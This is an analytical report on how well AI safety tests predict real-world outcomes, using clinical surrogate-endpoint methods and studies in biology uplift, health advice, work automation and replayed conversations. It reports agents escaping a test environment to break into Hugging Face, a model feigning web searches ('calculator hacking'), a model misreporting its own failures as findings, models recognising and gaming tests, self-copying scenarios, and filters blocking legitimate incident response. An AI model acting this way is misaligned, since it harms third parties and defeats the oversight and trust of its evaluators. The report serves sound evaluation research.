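| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which few medical surrogates reach, the team would need live trials for more than half of its changes.

These figures apply when the team knows the relationship exactly and the effects follow a normal distribution. A real team has to estimate the relationship from its record of past changes. In simulations with a 5% limit and 100 past changes, mistaken releases averaged 3.3% of all releases, but one record in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, 6% of records did. When a fifth of all changes came from a hidden group whose scores had a weaker link to outcomes, 26% of releases were mistaken against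 a limit of 10%, even though the estimate of R² was close to the truth.

Teams can also create a false relationship between score and outcome by combining different kinds of change. For example, prompt edits might tend to lower both and model swaps might tend to raise both, even though the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. Schultzberg gives a case like this in which the combined R² is 0.81. A team has to define its groups before looking at the results and estimate the relationship separately in each.

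### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After filtering, the analysis used 183 headline changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often readers clicked.

The measurements were reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks), but the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a 10% limit on risk, a headline would have needed a rating gain of 134 points for release, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore sent all 183 changes to a live trial.

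AI ratings could still predict clicks despite this result. The ratings measured clarity, and a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. The combined figure also covers ten kinds of headline change, with too few examples of each (9 to 27) to rule out a relationship within any one of them. More usefully, the result shows that the rule failed safely, because it left every decision to a live trial when the relationship was weak.

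*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same archive, with language models standing in for human readers. The models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect that headlines had on people. Calibrating the answers against human data closed the gap, so the method still needs some human data.

### A grader that treats two versions differently

An AI grader that makes the same errors on both versions of a product does fairly little damage, because it shrinks every effect by the same proportion and the team can correct for that. A grader that is less accurate on one version can make the worse version look better.

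Suppose the old version gives good replies to 63% of customers and the new one to 65%. A grader that passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones will pass 58.55% of the old version's replies and 60.25% of the new version's, so the improvement is still visible. Now suppose the new version writes in a different style, and the grader passes only 87% of its good replies. The new version's overall pass rate falls to 58.30%, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test tasks would make the measured difference more precise but would not correct this error.

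One known cause is that AI graders tend to favour text they wrote themselves. To detect the problem, people have to grade samples from both versions. If the team in this example knew only that the grader's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. In a safety test, a grader that recognised harmful answers mainly by older models' phrasing could make a new model look safer than it is.

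### Outcomes that disappear from view

Once a team adopts the rule, it stops running live trials on the changes with the highest scores. If the relationship between scores and outcomes then breaks down among those changes, the remaining data may not show it. Such a breakdown is likely when developers learn to raise the score without helping users.

Schultzberg simulated a case in which, from the seventh round of decisions, further score gains beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to users. In each round, the simulated team considered 150 changes and released about 19 without a live trial. About 31% of those releases were mistakes, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the changes that still went to live trials detected the breakdown in only 1.7% of runs.

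The solution is to keep running live trials on a random sample of the changes that the rule would release anyway. By auditing 40% of releases this way, the team detected the breakdown in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. The audits need not delay a release, because the company can give most users the new version and keep a small comparison group on the old one.

### How far this carries to safety

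Some safety questions fit the method well. A company that often adjusts its jailbreak filter could try each version on a random share of users and measure how many harmful requests succeed. After a hundred or more adjustments, it could estimate whether gains on its red-team tests predict that fewer harmful requests succeed in real use. It would have to measure real-use outcomes separately from the test results, since using the same AI grader for both would probably create the correlated errors that inflate R².

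Severe harms, such as a major cyberattack, are much harder to study this way because there are so few models. Suppose researchers had scores and perfectly measured outcomes for 20 independent models and found an R² of 0.6. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval would be about 0.26 to 0.82, too wide to tell a weak test from a strong one. With 200 models, it would be about 0.51 to 0.68. Researchers could get more data by combining old, weak models with new, strong ones, but this could produce a high R² that doesn't help them compare two similar new models.

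Severe harms are also rare. If none of the 20 models had caused one, the outcome would not vary and R² would be impossible to calculate. The researchers could still count failures, meaning models that passed the test and then contributed to serious harm. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 cases is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

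p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.139

So a perfect record in 20 cases is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 14%, or one model in seven. The number of cases needed grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls:

| Cases with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Real models are not independent, because each company reuses its data, training methods and safeguards. Suppose the 20 models came from five companies, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes at the same company. They would provide roughly as much information as eight independent models, and the upper limit would rise to about 31%.

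A developer who responds to a worrying score can prevent the harm it predicted, just as a doctor who responds to a poor reading can prevent an illness. OpenAI restricted Astra after its cyber results, so a lack of attacks using Astra would not show that the tests had overestimated the danger. Researchers would have to record each model's safeguards and compare models with similar safeguards. They would also have no outcomes to study for models that companies decided not to release.

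Nobody could justify releasing a model that looks dangerous just to find out whether the test was right. A regulator could instead randomly select some models that scored low on dangerous abilities and have experts examine them far more thoroughly, with better elicitation and close monitoring after release. These audits might expose dangerous abilities that the routine test had missed, but they would only partly show whether its scores predict real harm, because an audit is also a test and its own link to harm would need evidence.

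## How AI tests have compared with real-world outcomes

Nobody appears to have collected enough data to estimate trial-level surrogacy for AI safety tests. A few studies compare a test with something closer to the real-world outcome, such as whether novices succeed in a real laboratory or how often a model misbehaves after release. Most make only one comparison, so they can more easily show that a test is a poor proxy than that it is a good one.

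Some of these tests overstated the real effect. A model scored well, but people achieved little more by using it. Other tests understated the effect, and the model later did something that was hard to predict from its scores.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, the leading AI models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released that year, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But written tests don't cover manual skill or the use of unfamiliar equipment, and they supply complete questions that novices would have to work out for themselves.

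An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public study of this kind in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The researchers chose these models for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks.

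Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
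| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task among all participants. The difference in cell culture was close to significant (p = 0.059), and it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025). The result for this subgroup is weaker evidence because attendance was not random and access to AI may have affected who kept attending.

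Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to show whether the models helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

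Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but it is much smaller than one might expect from expert-level benchmark scores.

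The chat records help explain the difference. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in molecular cloning, which depends on choosing exact DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Among participants with AI, those who used it more heavily did not clearly do better at cell culture.

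*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study that used only computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and agent tasks. The questions came from existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which Hong and colleagues criticise for leaving out hands-on skill.

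A computer-based study can show whether novices can get a good answer from a model, and a laboratory trial can show whether they can act on it. Running both with the same people and models would show where the benefit is lost. A developer could then tell whether the old laboratory result would no longer apply if the model had a better chat interface or could interpret photographs of an experiment.

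Even a much larger trial would become outdated. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their results cannot support removing safeguards from a model released at the end of 2026. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that, when it was run, high scores on written biology tests did not guarantee a large benefit to novices.

### People asking for health advice

The comparison is clearer for medical advice, because researchers can give the same cases to a model alone and to a person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They asked 1,298 UK adults to read short medical scenarios, identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever methods they normally would.

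| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Choose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. The researchers also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A developer who tested only the model would have greatly overstated its value to the public. However, the participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or press harder for an answer. The models were also from 2024.

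Health tests can also go wrong if the grader knows too little about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI grader then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

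Without a user profile, the grader rated the advice as safe, at about 5. The same advice scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users. The score stayed the same or rose slightly for users with low vulnerability, so the average did not show the risk to highly vulnerable users.

Users might solve this problem by mentioning their circumstances, so the researchers tried adding up to five personal details to each question. One version used the details that users said they would be most likely to disclose, and another used those that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither version closed the gap. This is weaker evidence than the Oxford trial, because nobody acted on the advice and the researchers did not check the AI grader against a large set of human ratings. The study shows that the score depends on which user the evaluator has in mind, but it does not measure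 how often the advice hurts anyone.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call the variety in how people use AI "user entropy" and argue that most tests treat it as noise to remove. Their organisation, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, plans to have large panels of people use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks, and to record how they rely on, change or abandon the output. This would produce evidence that testing a model alone cannot, but the paper describes the design and reports no outcome data from it.

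### Software and research work

In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, but afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

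This result is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 METR reported that its follow-up data suggested a speed-up, but that it could not reliably measure the size. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and held back the ones where they expected it to help most, so the remaining data probably understated the benefit. Other uplift studies will face this problem as AI becomes a normal part of work, because a fair comparison needs participants willing to work without it.

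METR is also known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on this measure with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart predicted.

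Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. That may be right, but the comparison has weaknesses. Employees choose which tasks to give to a model, and success at work means something different from success on a test that a computer can grade. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. The figures suggest that benchmark tasks are tidier than office tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how large the difference is.

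The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure this difference using its own work. Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, then graded the results against the standards they apply to employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model. This first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

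The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on conventional benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments.

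A manager would reject or send back a result that meets only 65% of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time.

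In November Epoch published results for newer models. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's two rounds of results can be compared directly using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give the index score for Claude Fable 5.2.

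| Round | Model | Benchmark index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Higher, joint first | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Two models with different index scores did equally well on the work in October, while two with roughly equal scores differed by 17 percentage points on the work in November. An organisation that chose between the November models by index score would have missed a difference that mattered to it.

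Both comparisons used few tasks, though. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points either way. A different selection of tasks might therefore have produced almost no gap. The tasks also come from one small research organisation whose staff set the standard and did the grading.

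In the November round, the models also showed a bias towards their own text, preferring it to better human work. If Epoch had used them as graders, it would probably have concluded that they were much closer to replacing its staff.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index was new, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. The low scores confirm that benchmarks overstated how much paid work AI could take over, but scores are rising so quickly that any estimate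 of the gap is soon out of date.

### Replaying real conversations

Tests of behaviour can come closer to real use, because a developer already has records of what people say to its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. The method has five steps:

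1. Take a random sample of conversations that users had with an existing model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use an AI grader to count each known kind. Its frequency in the sample is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

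The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates of misbehaviour, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

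They compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. This comparison covers only disallowed content, where both methods apply. Across all 20 behaviours, replaying was right 84% of the time. A test made of hard cases can show that a failure is possible, but it is a poor guide to how common it will be.

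Predicted and observed rates correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so simply repeating the previous model's rates would probably also produce a high correlation. In a planned comparison with that simpler approach, the researchers found no evidence that their method was more accurate overall (p = 0.66).

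| Behaviours in GPT-5.4 | Replaying beat "no change" |
|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 20 |

The method was therefore most useful when something had changed, which is when a regulator would most want it. It also made one very large error, on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

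To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were the ones it had actually received, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. If the replay software had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since corrected a mismatch that they suspect was the main cause.

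Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, also provided a small test of the search for new misbehaviour. The researchers found afterwards that their search would have detected it before that release. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one, fairly common behaviour.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. The researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions, but only about 5% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones, so the forecast is less likely to understate misbehaviour that a model hides during tests.

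Outside evaluators cannot normally see a company's user records, so the researchers tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close decision. An evaluator could still use WildChat to roughly compare models from different companies.

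AI agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For internal coding work at OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of these systems. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only services, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This realism is encouraging, but it does not show that forecasts for agents are accurate.

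The study is also limited as evidence for qualification because its "outcome" is a reply that an AI grader labels as misbehaviour, and the same grader produced the forecast. Both figures would therefore omit any kind of deception the grader missed. The method also provides little evidence about rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

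### AI agents that attacked real websites

In July 2026, safety tests caused harm. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal datasets and obtained credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also inadvertently attacked other organisations during safety testing, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews.

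OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI had weakened their safeguards to find the upper limit of their abilities. According to Playtech's *Agenții OpenAI au atacat Hugging Face, dar nu s-au răzvrătit*, the agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold information about the benchmark, got out of the test environment and broke into the site to look for it.

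In these attacks, the agents used their hacking skills against a real organisation that had not agreed to take part, which is evidence that their success on simulated targets was not only an artefact of the simulations. But the attacks do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the agents had weakened safeguards, broad access and an instruction to find complex ways of exploiting a target. A customer's version of the same model would have had none of these by default.

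Earlier tests had given some warning of the behaviour. Playtech cites research in which AI agents worked together to get around security controls and extract data. Sometimes they did this without being told to attack, after being told only that a task was urgent and allowed no compromise. The earlier work apparently did not estimate the probability that agents would leave a particular test environment, or check that the environment could contain them.

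People are responsible for that second gap. Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of ExploitGym's developers, said that its tests are meant to run in isolation with tightly restricted network access, but companies can substitute their own setup. The ZDNET article argued that OpenAI could have prevented the incident with one reasonable precaution. An evaluator who records a model's network access only as a detail of the method may overlook that restricting it is also a safety control.

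The incident also showed that safeguards can block legitimate security work. Hugging Face, the victim, asked commercial AI models to help investigate the attack, but their filters blocked the requests, so the company used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A test that counts every refused cyber request as a success would have counted these refusals as successes.

OpenAI later built an evaluation modelled on the July incident and describes GPT-6 Astra as much better at restraining its own behaviour. AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks suggested the opposite, but the two findings could both be true, since a model may improve in one kind of situation and get worse in another. OpenAI cannot use the July incident as independent confirmation of the evaluation, because it based the evaluation on that incident. Confirmation would require later cases and a count of the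 test runs in which agents had similar access and stayed within their limits.

### Which tests overstated and which understated

Tests mostly overstated outcomes when a score for the model alone was used as a proxy for what people or organisations achieve with it. The clearest understatement, the forecast for calculator hacking, came from a test environment that did not match the real product. Most of these studies had no numerical forecast based on the test score, so "overstated" means only that the outcome fell short of what a reader might reasonably have inferred. The exception is the study by Williams and colleagues, which is also the only one in the table that directly measures the size of a test's error.

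| Study | Test or proxy | Outcome | Agreement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Written biology benchmarks | Novices' success in a laboratory | Overstated, though a modest benefit is likely | Too few successes to rule out a doubling; models from mid-2025 |
| Bean and colleagues | Models' own answers to medical scenarios | Decisions by people using the models | Strongly overstated | Invented illnesses; older models |
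| Kempermann and colleagues | Safety rating without a user profile | Safety rating with a profile | Overstated safety for vulnerable users | An AI grader; nobody acted on the advice |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own forecasts of time saved | Time taken on real tasks | Overstated, with the wrong direction | 16 developers; tools from early 2025 |
| Naam | Extrapolated METR time horizons | Length of tasks AI completes inside OpenAI | Overstated growth | Different tasks and definitions of success |
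| Kelly Hong | Index of benchmark scores | Work judged by Epoch's employee standard | Overstated readiness and missed a 17-point difference | Few tasks, all from one organisation |
| Williams and colleagues | Replies to replayed conversations | Misbehaviour rate after release | Good on the direction of large changes; understated calculator hacking 21-fold | Same AI grader on both sides; rare, severe failures |
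| The July 2026 incidents | Earlier tests of agents' hacking and conduct | Attacks on real organisations | Tests had shown similar conduct, but gave no rate | Weakened safeguards; no count of uneventful test runs |

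## Where AI safety tests differ from clinical endpoints

A regulator can compare a test with an outcome only if people agree on what the outcome is and someone can observe it. Medicine usually meets both conditions, and its qualification procedure also relies on several others that AI tests may not meet. The table lists six differences, with substitutes that researchers have proposed or that medical practice suggests.

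| Difference | What the medical procedure assumes | Why it may fail for AI | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | People agree on it and can count it | Many harms are disputed, diffuse or have never happened | Expert grading of indirect evidence |
| Subject | Measuring does not change it | A model may recognise a test and behave differently | Realistic test material, with a report on how recognisable it is |
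| Change | The drug stays the same | Developers update models and tools within weeks | Carrying evidence over between similar versions |
| Other people | The result depends mainly on the drug and the patient | Attackers, users and defenders adapt | Tests in stages, ending with real users |
| Mechanism | Biology suggests that a proxy will hold for similar drugs | Nothing comparable links different model families | Evidence from many families, or study of a model's internal workings |
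| Direction | A surrogate estimates a benefit | A capability test often sets an upper limit on harm | Medicine's surrogates for harm |

### Outcomes nobody can count

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its developers can no longer predict or steer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess, but the severe cases that worry researchers have never happened. Researchers therefore cannot count them the way a drug trial counts deaths or broken hips.

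In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers. Using the kinds of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish, they asked whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it and would carry over to real use. They set aside criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted measure, because no gold standard exists for any of these properties. A new liver marker, by contrast, can be compared with an accepted measure of liver damage.

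Three team members scored every study on these points. They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including deception and self-preservation. They rated self-copying "speculative" because two studies disagreed, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible". The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored better than "proceed with caution" on whether its findings would carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, the team doubts that any responsible study could do better, since a fully realistic test might cause the harm it is testing for.

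These judgements depend heavily on how strict the scorers are. Six of the eight properties would be rated speculative under stricter scoring, and deception and agency (acting independently towards a goal) would be rated highly plausible under more generous scoring. The team could not validate its scoring rules, because that would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. It also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive findings.

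More familiar harms, such as abusive or extremist content, do occur, but researchers rarely agree on how to weigh them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

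One paper suggests multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common that request is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 119 times as common as requests about self-harm in a public collection of chats. Users would therefore receive sexual content about 800 times as often as answers about self-harm. The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. The formula estimates only exposure, so someone still has to decide how much harm each answer does.

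Clinical endpoints are not always settled either. IFP, a US think tank, notes that many are slow, rare or ethically difficult to observe. The FDA says it approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint. Dean and colleagues point out that many drugs given accelerated approval based on surrogates never reach full approval after trials with real clinical endpoints. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* includes the reduction of amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease, a surrogate that experts have disputed for years. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the FDA gives no justification for the surrogates in its table.

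The FDA also allows evidence from animals when researchers cannot ethically produce an outcome in humans. Under this rule, it accepts an antibody response as evidence that an anthrax vaccine works. Regulators can therefore do without observing the human outcome, but they need a substitute in which the harm actually occurs, and loss of control over AI has no accepted substitute.

### Models that recognise a test

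An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better or worse than it would with real users, whereas scanning a patient's bones does not make them denser.

Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of the two. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate the current ability. Some of this ability may come from memory of published benchmarks, but that makes little difference to a safety test, since a model can game a test it remembers as easily as one it works out for itself.

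This seems to conflict with Uuk and colleagues' verdict that situational awareness is weakly implausible. But their review covered only models released up to mid-2025, and they defined situational awareness more broadly, to include a model's knowledge of its own workings. A regulator should not take this verdict as evidence that current models fail to recognise tests.

Recognising a test is different from acting on it, and here the evidence is mixed:

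- OpenAI reports that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of some behaviour evaluations.
- *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in chat and in control of simulated robots, found that three openly released models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion of a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. The study nevertheless found no systematic effect on outcomes.
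- Knecht and colleagues, whose work *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises, found that adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of openly released reasoning models.

The most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, so the difference in *SayDo* does not prove that suspicion made the models safer. Suspicion can also make a model less safe. In one case, a model suspected it was in a simulated test and considered that refusing might be the correct answer, but then decided that the testers probably wanted the task done and did it.

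Evaluators cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but considered it likely that models are sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

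Patients' awareness can affect medical measurements too. Some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor takes it, and patients who know they are receiving a new drug may report less pain. RAPS's *FDA NIH Unveil Glossary of Clinical Definitions* lists patient-reported outcomes among the recognised types, so this effect does not disqualify a measure. Trials deal with it by hiding which treatment each patient receives. The closest AI equivalent is test material that a model cannot distinguish from real use, such as Williams and colleagues' replayed conversations.

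Even real conversations can look like tests. Li and colleagues found that the model that had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like these conversations appeared. Rewriting the last few replies with another model did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible, and publishing a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A regulator could include this measure in the context of use, so that a low rate of misbehaviour on an easily recognised test would count for less.

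### What a model answers and what an agent does

Many behaviour tests ask a model what it would do in a described situation. TrustLLM, a widely cited example, casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers do not show how the same model would act as an agent. They identify four differences:

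- **Inputs.** A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and draws attention to the moral issue. An agent has to find the relevant facts among large amounts of other information.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a short list of answers. An agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, whereas an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
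- **Internal processing.** The software around an agent gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

In one of their examples, a model is about to be replaced. The questionnaire version states that the model could secretly copy itself and asks whether it would. In the realistic version, the news appears in an ordinary company email, alongside lunch plans and a fire safety policy. No one mentions copying, so the model would have to think of the idea and carry it out.

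The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare how models behave in chat and in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models often carried out harmful requests as agents, even without a jailbreak, though they usually refuse such requests in chat. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

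These results show that a model can give good answers and still behave badly, so a questionnaire alone is not enough to approve an agent. The answers may still help predict behaviour. Some of the paper's other evidence is about ability, such as the finding that models solve more problems with tools, and a gain in ability need not change what a model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Someone could settle it by giving many models both kinds of test and checking whether the scores agree.

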